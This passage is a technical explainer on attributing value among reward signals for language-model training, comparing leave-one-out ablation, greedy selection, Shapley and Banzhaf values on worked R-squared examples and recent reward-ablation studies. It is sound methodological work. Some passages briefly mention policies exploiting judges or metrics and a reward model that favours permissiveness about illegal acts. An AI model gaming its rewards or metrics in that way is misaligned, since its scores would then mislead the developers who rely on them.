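The value is therefore the squared coefficient times the part of the signal's variance that the other signals do not predict. A signal can score near zero because its coefficient is small or because the other signals predict nearly all of its variance.

In the running example, H's coefficient is (0.6 − 0.9 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.316. C predicts 81% of H's variance, so the denominator is the remaining 0.19.

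| Signal | R-squared alone | Coefficient | Variance the others do not predict | Leave-one-out value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (helpfulness judge) | 0.36 | 0.316 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| C (correctness judge) | 0.36 | 0.316 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| S (safety checker) | 0.16 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.16 |

The safety checker is the weakest of the three signals when each is used alone, but removing it lowers performance more than eight times as much as removing either judge.

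### Refitting or zeroing

A quicker test keeps the weights of the full regression and replaces H's scores with zero, their average. This removes all of βX from the prediction, including the part that C could have supplied, so R-squared falls by β² times the full variance of H, or 0.100, from 0.539 to 0.439. Refitting without H lowers it only to 0.520, because the regression raises C's coefficient from 0.316 to 0.6 to make up for the missing judge. Zeroing is the right test for a system that is already running and might lose a judge without warning, but it overstates H's value about fivefold for a developer who is deciding what to collect.

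Ablations of training rewards lie between the two. The developer usually sets one reward's weight to zero and retrains the policy, so the policy adapts but the weights on the remaining rewards stay the same. We can imitate this by adding H, C and S with equal weights and squaring the total's correlation with the outcome. The result is 0.533 with all three signals and 0.500 without C, a loss of 0.033, compared with 0.019 when the weights were refitted.

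### Two small losses do not add up

The three leave-one-out values sum to 0.198, but the signals together explain 0.539. The missing 0.341 is the redundancy between H and C. If we remove either judge, the other still supplies that information, so neither judge's leave-one-out value includes it.

Each leave-one-out value measures the effect of removing one signal while keeping all the others, so it is a serious mistake to treat the values as a list of signals to delete. H and C each have a value of 0.019, but removing both has an effect of 0.379, about ten times the sum of their separate values. Once H is removed, C's value rises from 0.019 to 0.36. A developer who wants to prune several signals should remove one and recompute all the values before considering another.

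Removing signals in groups exposes the problem earlier. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with the signal of interest, adding the other signals one at a time from most to least correlated with it, and computing the loss from dropping the group at each step. Starting from H, the losses are 0.019 for H, 0.379 for H and C, and 0.539 for all three. The jump at the second step shows that C is H's substitute. Dropping a useless signal along with its near-copies would cause no such jump.

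### A signal with no value alone

Correlation can also raise a leave-one-out value. Suppose a developer has only the helpfulness judge H and a verbosity detector V, which measures how wordy a response is. V has a correlation of 0 with the outcome, so it explains nothing alone, but it has a correlation of 0.6 with H because the judge scores wordy answers too high. The formula for two predictors gives 0.36 / (1 − 0.36) = 0.5625 for both signals together. Subtracting the 0.36 that H explains alone gives V a leave-one-out value of 0.2025.

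V is a suppressor, like the word count described earlier, and its coefficient is −0.5625. Because V alone explains nothing, H's leave-one-out value is the full 0.5625, which is more than the 0.36 that H explains by itself. The two leave-one-out values now sum to 0.765, which exceeds the total. A sum below the total indicates that the signals mainly replace one another, and a sum above it indicates that they mainly support one another.

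The benefit depends on V having a negative weight. If a developer added V to H as a reward with equal positive weight, the sum's squared correlation with the outcome would be only 0.1125, and removing V would raise it to 0.36. V's leave-one-out value is therefore about −0.25 with these fixed weights, compared with +0.2025 with fitted weights. A refitted regression can always give a useless predictor a weight of zero, so its leave-one-out values are never negative (apart from sampling error), but those from a reward ablation can be.

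### Four extreme cases

Verdinelli and Wasserman use four simple cases to compare LOCO with the Shapley value, which averages a signal's contribution over all orders of adding the signals. Both are used to measure the importance of X₁ when the outcome is βX₁ + γX₂ + … + γX_d plus noise. Every signal has variance 1, and the signals are either independent or exact copies of one another.

| Case | Coefficient of X₁ | Coefficient of each other signal | Signals | LOCO for X₁ | Shapley value for X₁ |
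|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | β | 0 | independent | β² | β² |
| 2 | β | 0 | identical | 0 | β²/d |
| 3 | 0 | γ | independent | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | γ | identical | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

LOCO and the Shapley value agree when the signals are independent. When the signals are identical, LOCO is always zero because any copy can replace X₁, while the Shapley value splits what the copies jointly explain equally among all d of them.

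The last entry corrects the paper, which prints γ²d² for case 4. If all the signals equal X₁, the outcome is γ(d − 1)X₁ plus noise, and the explained variance is γ²(d − 1)². Dividing this equally among d signals gives each one γ²(d − 1)²/d. For ten signals and γ = 1, the explained variance is 81 and each share is 8.1. The printed formula would give X₁ alone a value of 100, which exceeds the total explained variance.

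Verdinelli and Wasserman regard cases 2 and 4 as distortions. In case 2, both measures make X₁ look unimportant when it has many copies, although the outcome is built from it. In case 4, the Shapley value can be large for a signal with a coefficient of zero. Their objection matters to a scientist who wants to know what the outcome depends on. It matters less to a developer choosing among reward signals, who can drop one of several identical signals because they are interchangeable. When signals are identical, no amount of data can answer the scientist's question, because the data would be the same whichever signal had the nonzero coefficient. Corrected versions of LOCO can't answer it either.

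### Values near zero are hard to measure

Developers care most about small leave-one-out values, since they use these to decide which signals to drop, and small values are the hardest to estimate. LOCO is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative, and the usual normal approximation for its sampling error breaks down as the true value approaches zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman know of no fully satisfactory confidence interval. Their remedy, which they call ad hoc, widens an ordinary interval at each end by the outcome's standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size.

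For an outcome with variance 1 and 1,000 scored responses, the widening is 0.032, which is larger than H's value of 0.019. We would need about 2,800 responses before the widening alone fell below 0.019. The estimate also depends on the choice of model. In a simulation with 20 other correlated predictors, standard random forests increasingly underestimated a predictor's importance as the correlation rose, and Verdinelli and Wasserman had to fit a linear regression first and then train the forest on the residuals.

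### What a null result can mean in a reward ablation

When removing a reward changes little, the reward may be redundant, it may be irrelevant to the outcome being measured, or the experiment may be too small to detect its effect. Recent ablations include examples of all three, and most have more than one plausible explanation.

The clearest problem with an experiment in *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is that it uses too little data. Its four "reward components" (correctness, efficiency, reflection and diversity) are instructions in a prompt, and no training takes place. The experiment tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 100 reasoning questions under five versions of the prompt. The model answered 73% correctly with all four components, 75% without efficiency, 71% without reflection, 71% without diversity, and 73% with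 correctness alone.

Yu and colleagues put the margin of error at about 8.7 points for each score and conclude that the data support their hypothesis that removing a component leaves accuracy unchanged. The data are equally compatible with a component that raises or lowers accuracy by several points. If the versions' answers were independent, detecting a two-point difference at two standard errors would take about 4,000 questions per version. A question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive, since all versions answered the same questions, but the paper gives only totals. The correctness-only version is useful because it removes three components at once and would reveal redundancy among them if the sample were large enough. Removing the diversity component may also have had little effect because it was designed to vary an agent's searches and tool calls, and these questions involve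 no tools.

An outcome can also reward the wrong behaviour. In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model to analyse scientific arguments. They rewarded correct answers, the share of the reasoning traceable to the source text, format, and faithfulness (consistency between the reasoning and the answer). They then repeated the training, leaving out one reward at a time.

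Removing the faithfulness reward raised accuracy at detecting evidence from 71.0% to 99.5% but lowered the F1 score from 43.2 to 33.25, so the reward looks harmful by accuracy and helpful by F1. F1 combines how many cases of a label a model finds with how often it is right when it uses that label. It is the more informative metric here because about 98% of the examples in the dataset have the same label, "not enough information", and a model can get high accuracy by always giving that label. If F1 is averaged over the three possible labels, 33.25 is exactly the score of a model that always gives the most common label when 99.5% of the test answers have it. Removing the source-text reward also gave 99.5% accuracy and an F1 of 33.25.

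That explanation does not cover claim detection, where removing the faithfulness reward raised accuracy from 84.75% to 99% and F1 from 82.5 to 95.4. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona suspect that the model exploits weaknesses in the metrics, and they keep the reward because it helps reduce logical errors. The ablation did not measure logical errors, so it cannot test that reason. Alternatively, the comparison run with all four rewards may have gone badly or been too short. Leaving out any one of the source-text, format and faithfulness rewards improved the model's written rebuttals by a similar amount, from 14.75 to between 19.5 and 20.7 on a measure of word overlap with human rebuttals. In a separate comparison in the paper, a one-billion-parameter model trained by the main method scored 20.24 on rebuttals and 95.5% on claim detection.

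Only removing the correctness reward had a clear effect. Without it, accuracy at deciding whether evidence supports or refutes a claim fell from 68.75% to 7.5%. Guessing between the two labels would give about 50%, so the model probably gave neither label in most answers.

### When the losses exceed the gain

A comparison run that goes unusually well causes the opposite error, since every leave-one-out value in a study subtracts from the same full run. This is a concern in an IBM experiment on tool use by Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on five rewards with fixed weights:

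- validity (0.5), for calls that name a real tool, have the required parameters and run without error
- coverage (0.5), for completing the required steps in order
- tool names (0.2), for choosing tools that appear in the reference solution
- efficiency (0.15), a penalty for too many calls
- argument values (0.1), for filling in the right values

The model was retrained once for each signal, with that signal's weight set to zero. The three benchmarks test function calling over several turns (BFCL), customer-service conversations (τ²-bench) and individual tool-use skills (T-Eval).

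| Training | BFCL | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| All five rewards | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Without validity | 23.8 | 30.7 | 74.8 |
| Without coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
| Without efficiency | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Without tool names | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
| Without argument values | 30.6 | 24.5 | 77.6 |

On BFCL, the five leave-one-out values sum to 16.0 points, although training with all five rewards gained only 10.2. As with H and V, this could mean that the rewards support one another. The tool-name reward may be an example. It overlaps with the coverage reward, which already requires the right tool name, but Abdelaziz and colleagues added it because the model so rarely chose the right tools early in training that coverage gave it little to learn from.

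Luck could produce the same total. If the full run had scored three points lower on BFCL, the five values would have summed to 1.0. The paper gives one score per version with no error bars, and another of its experiments suggests that swings of this size occur. When Abdelaziz and colleagues generated the training data with a different language model, the full-reward score on BFCL fell from 29.0 to 22.6. They describe these results as within noise. If a drop of 6.4 points is noise, so is every drop in the BFCL column from removing a single reward, since the largest is 6.0. If the 6.4-point drop is a real effect of the data, the ablation is more credible but the method is less robust than they say.

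The small changes on τ²-bench probably have different explanations. Dropping efficiency changed the score by 0.1, perhaps because the benchmark counts completed tasks and the model still completed them despite the extra calls. Dropping coverage changed it by 0.4, and coverage may be redundant because the name, validity and argument rewards check some of the same things. Confirming that would require removing several of these rewards together, but Abdelaziz and colleagues removed only one at a time.

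They also tested a stricter efficiency penalty. The normal penalty applies only when the model makes more than 1.5 times as many calls as the reference solution, while the strict one applies to any call beyond the reference number. Training with the strict penalty gave a BFCL score of 22.4, worse than the 25.0 with no penalty. The efficiency reward's leave-one-out value is 4.0 with the normal penalty and −2.6 with the strict one. An ablation tests a reward as its designers wrote and weighted it, so a poor score doesn't necessarily mean that the quality they wanted to reward is unimportant.

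*Atlas* (Wu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer losses but omits the most important comparison, a run without the reward for correct final answers. The researchers trained a small model to route each question to a suitable language model and tool, rewarding it for correct format, a correct final answer and choosing the best-performing language model. The average score over ten benchmarks was 59.4% with all three rewards, 56.3% without the selection reward and 53.3% without the format reward. On HumanEval, a set of coding problems, removing the selection reward lowered the score by 3.1 points and removing the format reward lowered it by 7.4, while three repeats of the full method had a standard deviation of only 0.6. The 6.6-point drops on a 30-problem mathematics exam are weaker evidence, because each amounts to two problems.

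The format reward probably matters as a precondition. Wu and colleagues explain that without it the model produces malformed tool calls that derail the rest of the attempt. They call the format and answer rewards essential, but they never removed the answer reward. We also cannot find its value by subtracting the measured losses from the total gain. The full method gained 23.0 points over the untrained model, and the two measured losses total 9.2. The remaining 13.8 points could include gains that any of the three rewards would have produced, and leave-one-out values do not have to sum to the total.

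### Adding signals one at a time

A developer can also add signals one at a time instead of removing them. Greedy selection starts with no signals and, at each step, adds the one that most improves the outcome given those already chosen. If each signal's credit is the improvement it made when added, the credits always sum to the joint result. In the running example, H and C tie for first place. If H is added first, the credits are 0.36 for H, 0.16 for S and 0.019 for C. If C is added first, H and C swap values. Whichever of the two is added first gets all the credit they share, and with real data a difference in the third decimal place could decide the order.

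Greedy selection has an advantage over ranking signals by their separate correlations because it recomputes the gains at every step. The verbosity detector V adds nothing at the start but adds 0.2025 after H is selected.

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, use greedy selection to work out what a reward model rewards. Their method, Obj-Disco, collects a policy's responses from several points during training and looks for plain-language objectives that explain the rewards. In each round, it randomly samples 100 prompts and keeps the 25 where the objectives found so far predict the reward least accurately. A language model reads the responses to those prompts and proposes new objectives, such as "increase response length". An AI judge scores responses on each proposed objective, and the method selects the objective that most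 reduces the remaining error. It adds that objective to the list if several judges score it consistently and its average score follows a smooth trend over training.

At the end, Obj-Disco refits the weights of all the objectives on the list, which removes part of the order problem. If H, C and S all entered, H and C would get equal weights whichever entered first. But order still affects which objectives enter. If the list had room for only two, it would contain S and one of the two judges, and a reader might conclude that the reward model ignores the quality the other judge measures. Obj-Disco's regression also allows only positive weights, so a suppressor like V could enter only in reverse, as a preference for brevity.

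Chen and colleagues show the lists from four trials on the same reward model, which its developers had trained to favour helpful answers. Every list starts with some version of "specific or detailed responses", but the weight of this objective ranges from 0.33 to 0.78. In the trial where it is 0.35, response length appears as a separate objective with a weight of 0.27, so weight that went to a single objective in other trials may be split between the two. One list includes greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts, while another includes less endorsement of them. The order of entry and the random choices of prompts and proposals all contribute to these differences.

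The lists can still be good substitutes for the original reward. In the main experiments, policies trained on the discovered objectives consistently earned more than 90% as much reward as policies trained on the original signal. But when objectives overlap, several lists can predict a reward about equally well, so an objective's absence from one list is weak evidence that the reward model ignores it. Obj-Disco listed a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 trials on the helpfulness reward model, so a developer who ran it once would have had about a 41% chance of seeing none.

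## Shapley attribution: averaging over every order

When we add signals one at a time, whichever of H and C enters first gets the credit that the two share. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley removed this kind of accident from a related problem, how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. The method goes through every order in which the members could join, records what each one adds on joining, and averages. Here the members are training signals, the proceeds are the outcome v, and the averages are the signals' Shapley values. (Shapley methods that divide one reward among the words of an answer, as *SCAR* (2025) does, or among several candidate answers, as *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) does, address a different problem, because their members are pieces of model output and not the signals that score it.)

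### Six orders and one formula

Three signals can enter the regression in six orders. The eight R-squared values in the running example determine how much each signal adds in each order.

| Order of joining | H adds | C adds | S adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, C, S | 0.360 | 0.019 | 0.160 |
| H, S, C | 0.360 | 0.019 | 0.160 |
| S, H, C | 0.360 | 0.019 | 0.160 |
| C, H, S | 0.019 | 0.360 | 0.160 |
| C, S, H | 0.019 | 0.360 | 0.160 |
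| S, C, H | 0.019 | 0.360 | 0.160 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.160 |

H adds 0.36 when it comes before C and 0.019 when it comes after. Each happens in half of the orders, so H and C split their joint 0.379 equally. The safety checker adds 0.16 in every position. Every row sums to 0.539, so the averages do too.

Listing orders becomes hopeless quickly, since ten signals have more than 3.6 million of them. But what a signal adds depends only on which signals came before it, not on how they were arranged, so we can group the orders. Suppose there are n signals, and exactly the set A comes before signal i. (A is a new letter because S already stands for the safety checker.) The members of A can arrive in |A|! different orders, where |A| is the number of signals in A and the exclamation mark multiplies together all the whole numbers up to that one, with 0! equal to 1. The signals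 after i can arrive in (n − |A| − 1)! orders. Dividing by the n! orders in total gives the share of orders in which A comes before i, and this share is the weight in the usual formula:

φᵢ = Σ [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ].

The sum runs over every set A that does not contain i. For H, the empty set and {C, S} each have weight 1/3, while {C} and {S} each have weight 1/6. The four terms are 0.120, 0.006, 0.003 and 0.060, which again add up to 0.189.

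Using these weights is equivalent to averaging a signal's contributions over all sets of the same size, then averaging those averages across sizes, with each size counted equally. When v is R-squared, the result equals general dominance in dominance analysis. The standalone value uses only the empty set, and the leave-one-out value uses only the set of all the other signals.

### Two rankings of the same signals

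Leave-one-out ablation scores the safety checker at 0.16 and each of the two judges at 0.019, but the Shapley value ranks both judges above the safety checker.

The leave-one-out ranking is useful to a developer who has all three signals and wants to decide which one to stop paying for. The Shapley ranking is useful for dividing credit among them. Suppose three outside teams built the signals and the developer wants to split a bonus according to what the signals achieve together. Paying the teams behind H and C only 0.019 each would leave nearly two thirds of the result uncredited.

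We can also interpret the Shapley value without a bonus. *Compositional RL* (2026), which applies the method to language models that reason together, describes a model's Shapley value as its expected usefulness over every group it might end up in. We can interpret a signal's value the same way if we don't know which other signals will be available.

Neither ranking reliably identifies the best subset of signals to use. A developer who can use only two signals and chooses those with the highest Shapley values gets H and C, with an R-squared of 0.379. Pairing either judge with the safety checker would give 0.52, and choosing by leave-one-out values leads to such a pair. If the developer can use only one signal, Shapley values lead to the better choice, a judge with an R-squared of 0.36, while leave-one-out values lead to the safety checker, at 0.16.

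### What the axioms demand of a signal's credit

Shapley proved that this average is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. The survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) states them for dividing a model's goodness of fit among its input features, and they carry over to training signals with little change.

**Efficiency.** The credits must sum to the value of all the signals together, which is 0.539 in the example. The leave-one-out values summed to 0.198.

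**Symmetry** requires that two signals receive equal credit if they would add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them. H and C meet this condition, although they are not copies of each other.

The **dummy** property requires that a signal receive zero if adding it never changes v, whatever other signals are present. A random number would meet this condition, apart from sampling error. The verbosity detector V does not, because it raises v by 0.2025 when added to H, even though it predicts nothing alone. When these are the only two signals, V's Shapley value is half of that increase, 0.101, and H's is 0.461.

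**Linearity** requires that if v is the sum of two other value functions, each signal's credit is the sum of its credits under those two. A developer who adds a policy's scores on a mathematics test and a safety test can therefore compute the credits for each test separately and add them. The axiom does not apply in the same way if the developer adds two outcomes for each response and then runs a single regression, because the R-squared for the summed outcome is generally not the sum of the two separate R-squareds.

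The uniqueness proof is often the main argument for using Shapley values, but it requires all the axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that for any two of the three axioms it discusses, some other rule satisfies both and violates the third. Leave-one-out values, for example, satisfy symmetry, dummy and linearity but violate efficiency. The proof therefore gives no reason to prefer Shapley values to someone who doesn't think credits need to add up to the total.

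### Adding a clone

Suppose the developer now adds an exact copy of C. The copy gives every response the same score as C, so adding it to any set that already contains C leaves v unchanged, and R-squared for all the signals stays at 0.539. A method that measures information should therefore give the same results as before.

H now comes before both copies in only a third of the orders. It adds 0.36 in those orders and 0.019 in the rest, so its value is 0.36/3 + 0.019 × 2/3 = 0.133. The two copies split the remaining 0.246 of the 0.379 equally, at 0.123 each. The safety checker's value is still 0.16, and it now ranks first.

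All the axioms still hold. The clone is not a dummy, because it adds 0.36 when it arrives before H and C. C and its clone receive equal credit, as symmetry requires. The axioms take the list of signals as given, and the developer changed that list by adding the clone.

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove that a signal and its copy together never have a lower Shapley total than the signal had alone, provided two conditions hold. The value function must be submodular, meaning that a signal never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. A copy must also add nothing to a set that already contains the original or another copy.

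The proof relies on the fact that copying a signal moves weight toward small sets. With three signals, the Shapley value gives equal weight, 1/3 each, to C's average contribution to sets of zero, one and two other signals. After C is copied once, the weights for the combined total of C and its clone are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. In a submodular game, a signal contributes at least as much to a set as to any larger set containing it, so the total cannot fall. In our example, C contributes 0.36 alone and 0.019 when added to both other signals, so the total rises by (0.36 − 0.019)/6 = 0.057, a sixth of the redundancy between H and C.

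Each further copy of C raises the copies' combined Shapley value by less than the one before, and the total approaches C's standalone value of 0.36. With ten copies in all, the total is 0.329 and H's value is 0.050. As more copies are added, H's value falls toward its leave-one-out value of 0.019.

The first condition matters because, when signals support one another, copying one can lower its combined credit instead of raising it. If the only signals are H and the verbosity detector V, adding a copy of H lowers H's combined credit from 0.461 to 0.428. V is useful only once H is present, and with two copies of H, V comes after at least one of them in a larger share of the orders. Adding a copy of V instead also lowers V's combined credit, from 0.101 to 0.068.

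Economists and computer scientists who design markets for data treat copying as cheating. In an example from *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), two sellers offer identical features and each receives half of the payment. If one of them lists the same feature a second time, that seller's share rises to two thirds. The paper concludes that Shapley fairness is "inadequate for freely replicable goods". *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reproduced the effect with real data. One party held images of the digits 0 and 8, the other held images of 2 and 8, and they trained a joint classifier to recognise all three digits. As the second party added up to four copies of its images, its combined Shapley value rose and the first party's fell.

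This can happen to training signals without anyone cheating. A developer who prompts one judge for "helpfulness" and again for "usefulness", or runs the same judge under two prompt styles, has made a near-copy. Han and colleagues cover near-copies too. If each of k + 1 near-copies adds at most ε to any set that contains another of them, and otherwise contributes what an exact copy would, their total attribution exceeds that of exact copies by at most (k + 1)ε, so a little added noise has little effect on the total.

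One remedy is to treat a group of similar signals as a single member, and Verdinelli and Wasserman note that the formula extends easily to groups. If C and its clone join and leave together, H's value returns to 0.189. But someone has to decide which signals to group. Many people would group H and C, which correlate at 0.9. Doing so gives "the judges" a combined 0.379 but doesn't show how to divide it between them.

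### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value, which political scientists use to measure voting power, also averages a signal's contributions, but it weights every set equally, while Shapley weights every size of set equally. With three signals, H can join four sets of the other signals, and each counts a quarter. The result is (0.36 + 0.019 + 0.36 + 0.019)/4 = 0.189, the same as the Shapley value. The two methods give different values when we add the clone.

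| Method | H | C | Clone of C | S | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, three signals | 0.189 | 0.189 | – | 0.160 | 0.539 |
| Shapley, with clone | 0.133 | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.160 | 0.539 |
| Banzhaf, three signals | 0.189 | 0.189 | – | 0.160 | 0.539 |
| Banzhaf, with clone | 0.104 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.160 | 0.454 |
| Leave-one-out, three signals | 0.019 | 0.019 | – | 0.160 | 0.198 |
| Leave-one-out, with clone | 0.019 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.179 |

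C and its clone together have a Banzhaf value of 0.189, the same as C had alone. Han and colleagues prove that a first copy leaves the total unchanged under the same two conditions, and that more copies reduce it. After k copies, the total is (k + 1)/2ᵏ times the original, so a data seller gains nothing by copying.

H's Banzhaf value still falls, from 0.189 to 0.104, which is a larger drop than under Shapley. H adds 0.36 to the sets that contain neither copy of C, as before, but these are now two sets out of eight instead of two out of four. So the Banzhaf value removes the incentive to copy a signal, but copies can still lower the values of the other signals. It also isn't efficient. After the clone is added, the values sum to 0.454, which leaves 0.085 of the joint R-squared unassigned.

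Han and colleagues also construct a "Robust Shapley value", which reduces the weight of small sets. In the running example, it changes C's total from 0.129 to 0.126, while H drops from 0.129 to 0.073. Leave-one-out is the only method in the table that keeps H's credit unchanged, but it gives both copies of C zero credit. A developer who reports any of these numbers should therefore say how they counted the signals. It is easy to check how much the ranking depends on the count by duplicating one signal and recomputing the credits.

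### Why low credit does not make a signal expendable

Developers often want attribution so that they can delete low-scoring signals. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) analyses how this goes wrong with training examples rather than signals. In its model, the training data fall into clusters, and each cluster contributes a fixed utility u as long as at least one of its members is present, with further members adding nothing.

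A member of a cluster of n adds u only when it arrives before the rest of its cluster. This happens in 1/n of the orders, so its Shapley value is u/n. The Banzhaf value uses a randomly chosen set. The member adds u only if the other n − 1 members are all absent from the set, and each is absent half the time, so its Banzhaf value is u/2ⁿ⁻¹. In a cluster of five, the Shapley value is 0.2u and the Banzhaf value is 0.0625u. Both methods give members of large clusters low scores, even if the cluster as a whole is indispensable.

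If eight examples fall into clusters of three, two, two and one, with each cluster worth the same, we could delete four examples without losing any value by keeping one from every cluster. But the three lowest Shapley values all belong to the cluster of three, so a developer who deletes the lowest-valued examples first loses that whole cluster with the third deletion. Leave-one-out values are zero for every example except the one that has a cluster to itself, so they can't be used to rank the other seven.

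The same problem occurs in our clone test. With the clone included, the safety checker has the highest Shapley value and the three members of the judge family have the lowest. Deleting all three leaves an R-squared of 0.16, while keeping any one of them would have given 0.36.

Brajovic and colleagues see a similar pattern in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They estimated Banzhaf values for the training images twice, once from 1,000 trained models and once from 10,000, and deleted the images with the lowest values first. Both sets of estimates did better than random deletion until about half of the images were gone. After that, accuracy with the 10,000-model estimates fell well below random deletion, while accuracy with the 1,000-model estimates stayed slightly above it. More models should give more accurate values, so estimation error probably doesn't explain the drop.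 A plausible explanation is that accurate values closely reflect the bias against large clusters, while random noise in the rougher values spares some members of each cluster.

Recomputing the values after every deletion partly solves the problem. When a cluster of three worth u loses one member, each survivor's Shapley value rises from u/3 to u/2, and the last survivor has the full u. If all clusters are worth the same, this keeps one member of each for as long as possible. It can fail if some clusters are worth more than others. A lone example worth 0.2 would be deleted before any member of a cluster of three worth 1, because those members have 0.33 each, even though deleting one of them would lose nothing.

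*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to training signals, because it studies a kind of checklist that developers use as a reward. An AI judge answers yes or no to each check, and an output passes only if every answer is yes. When several checks fail the same output, the Shapley value splits the failure equally among them, for the same reason that it splits a cluster's u equally among its members. A check gets credit for the flawed outputs it catches and blame for the correct outputs it fails. Computing these shares takes one pass over the answers the judge has already given.

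Asgari and colleagues give a small example with four checks, A to D. Check A alone catches one flawed output, A and B both catch another, and B, C and D all catch a third. D also fails a correct output. B's credit is 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83, yet deleting B loses nothing, because other checks catch everything that B catches. In their words, "credit that is shared does not protect a check". Deleting both B and C is also harmless, but then only D catches the third output, so D becomes essential even though D itself has not changed.

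Their rule for deletions therefore ignores shared credit. It blocks the removal of any check that is the only one to catch some flawed output, which amounts to a leave-one-out test on each output. They applied the rule to rubrics that language models had revised repeatedly without human labels. In 12 chains of revisions, the models had deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 were the only check to catch some flawed report, and only 2 had failed any correct report.

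The rule works only when the labelled data contain the flaw a check is meant to catch. One open-ended check asked whether a security report mentioned every other real weakness. Each test environment had only one report that needed this check, and the procedure withheld that report's label when deciding whether to keep the check. The check therefore appeared redundant, and the rule allowed its deletion. The rubric then caught between 25% and 50% of such omissions, down from 100%. An attribution of zero can mean that a signal is useless or that nothing in the sample tested it, and attribution alone doesn't distinguish the two.

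The right set of signals also depends on how many the developer can keep. Suppose two specialist judges each correlate at 0.6 with the outcome and not at all with each other, and a general judge is a noisy mixture of the two that correlates at 0.7 with the outcome. The general judge is the best single signal, with an R-squared of 0.49 compared with 0.36 for each specialist. But the best pair is the two specialists, with an R-squared of 0.72 compared with 0.55 for the general judge and one specialist. No single ranking can identify both the best signal and the best pair, because the best signal is not in the best pair.

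Brajovic and colleagues find this in data too. They chose the best subsets for keeping 5%, 10% and 15% of a dataset, and each choice gave its highest accuracy at the size it was made for, with a steep drop on either side. Their other results make the effect look less extreme. Across six budgets from 5% to 30%, the larger chosen subsets largely contained the smaller ones, and on average only 6.8% of examples were regularly chosen at exactly one budget. Still, only 0.2% were regularly chosen at all six.

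### Objections to the axioms, and the defence

Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that Shapley values are far more complicated and take far more computation than leave-one-out (LOCO) values but "have little to offer beyond LOCO". They raise four objections besides the distortion by correlation, which their four extreme cases illustrate.

They doubt that a measure's behaviour on every submodel should matter, since most submodels predict badly and nobody would use them. In the running example, 0.18 of H's Shapley value of 0.189 comes from sets without C. A developer who will certainly keep C has no reason to care about those sets. The objection is weaker if the developer might lose C, for instance because its provider withdraws the model or the policy learns to exploit it. H's usefulness as a replacement then matters a great deal, and the leave-one-out value of 0.019 does not reflect it.

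They also criticize efficiency, the requirement that the shares add up to the total, because there may be no sensible way to divide the total like this when signals interact. The 0.2025 that V adds to H exists only when both are present. Shapley gives half of it to each, but nothing in the data makes half more correct than a third.

They also find the numbers hard to interpret. A leave-one-out value is a loss that a developer could observe, but no developer could observe H's Shapley value of 0.189, because H adds either 0.36 or 0.019, depending on the order. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) takes up this criticism and adds that Shapley values can be above zero for irrelevant predictors, which undermines their use for selecting features. The 0.189 can be read as H's share of 0.539, but only if one already accepts the rule for sharing.

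Cost is the last objection. An exact calculation needs v for all 2ⁿ sets. How serious this is depends on what v requires. With ten signals and a regression on existing scores there are 1,024 regressions, which a laptop finishes in seconds, whereas 1,024 training runs are out of reach for most developers. (Cheaper stand-ins for training make exact values possible in some cases, as in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), which evaluated all 512 combinations of nine data sources.)

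Defenders of Shapley values appeal to symmetry. Verdinelli and Wasserman quote the statisticians Williamson and Feng, who see it as an advantage that Shapley values give two interchangeable predictors the same positive credit rather than zero. On this view, fairness requires equal credit for interchangeable signals, and a rule distorts their importance if it gives two good judges no credit because either could replace the other. *Compositional RL* goes further and defines a model's strength in a group as its Shapley value, on the grounds that no other rule satisfies the axioms.

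This defence is a convincing reply to leave-one-out if the question is about shares of credit, but it does not address the clone test. Equal credit for equal signals is fair only if we have counted the signals fairly, and the axioms don't determine whether one judge under two prompts is one signal or two. The defence is therefore strongest where something outside the data fixes the list of signals, such as three separate teams or contracts, and weakest where a developer can create another signal by writing another prompt.

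Verdinelli and Wasserman do see a benefit in looking at many submodels, but suggest weighting them differently. The weighting they give as an example favours sets that predict well and are only weakly related to the signal being evaluated. In our example, this would favour {S} when we evaluate H, and give both judges close to 0.36. The credits would then sum to about 0.88, well above the 0.539 available, so this version gives up efficiency to describe each signal without the signals correlated with it.

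### Estimating the values by sampling orders

With 20 signals there are more than a million sets, so computing v for all of them is slow even when each takes only a regression. The standard shortcut is to draw orders at random. For each order, we start from the empty set, add the signals one by one, and record how much v changes at each step. This gives one change for every signal and requires only n + 1 values of v. A signal's estimate is the average of its recorded changes. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) explains that this estimate is unbiased and that its typical error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

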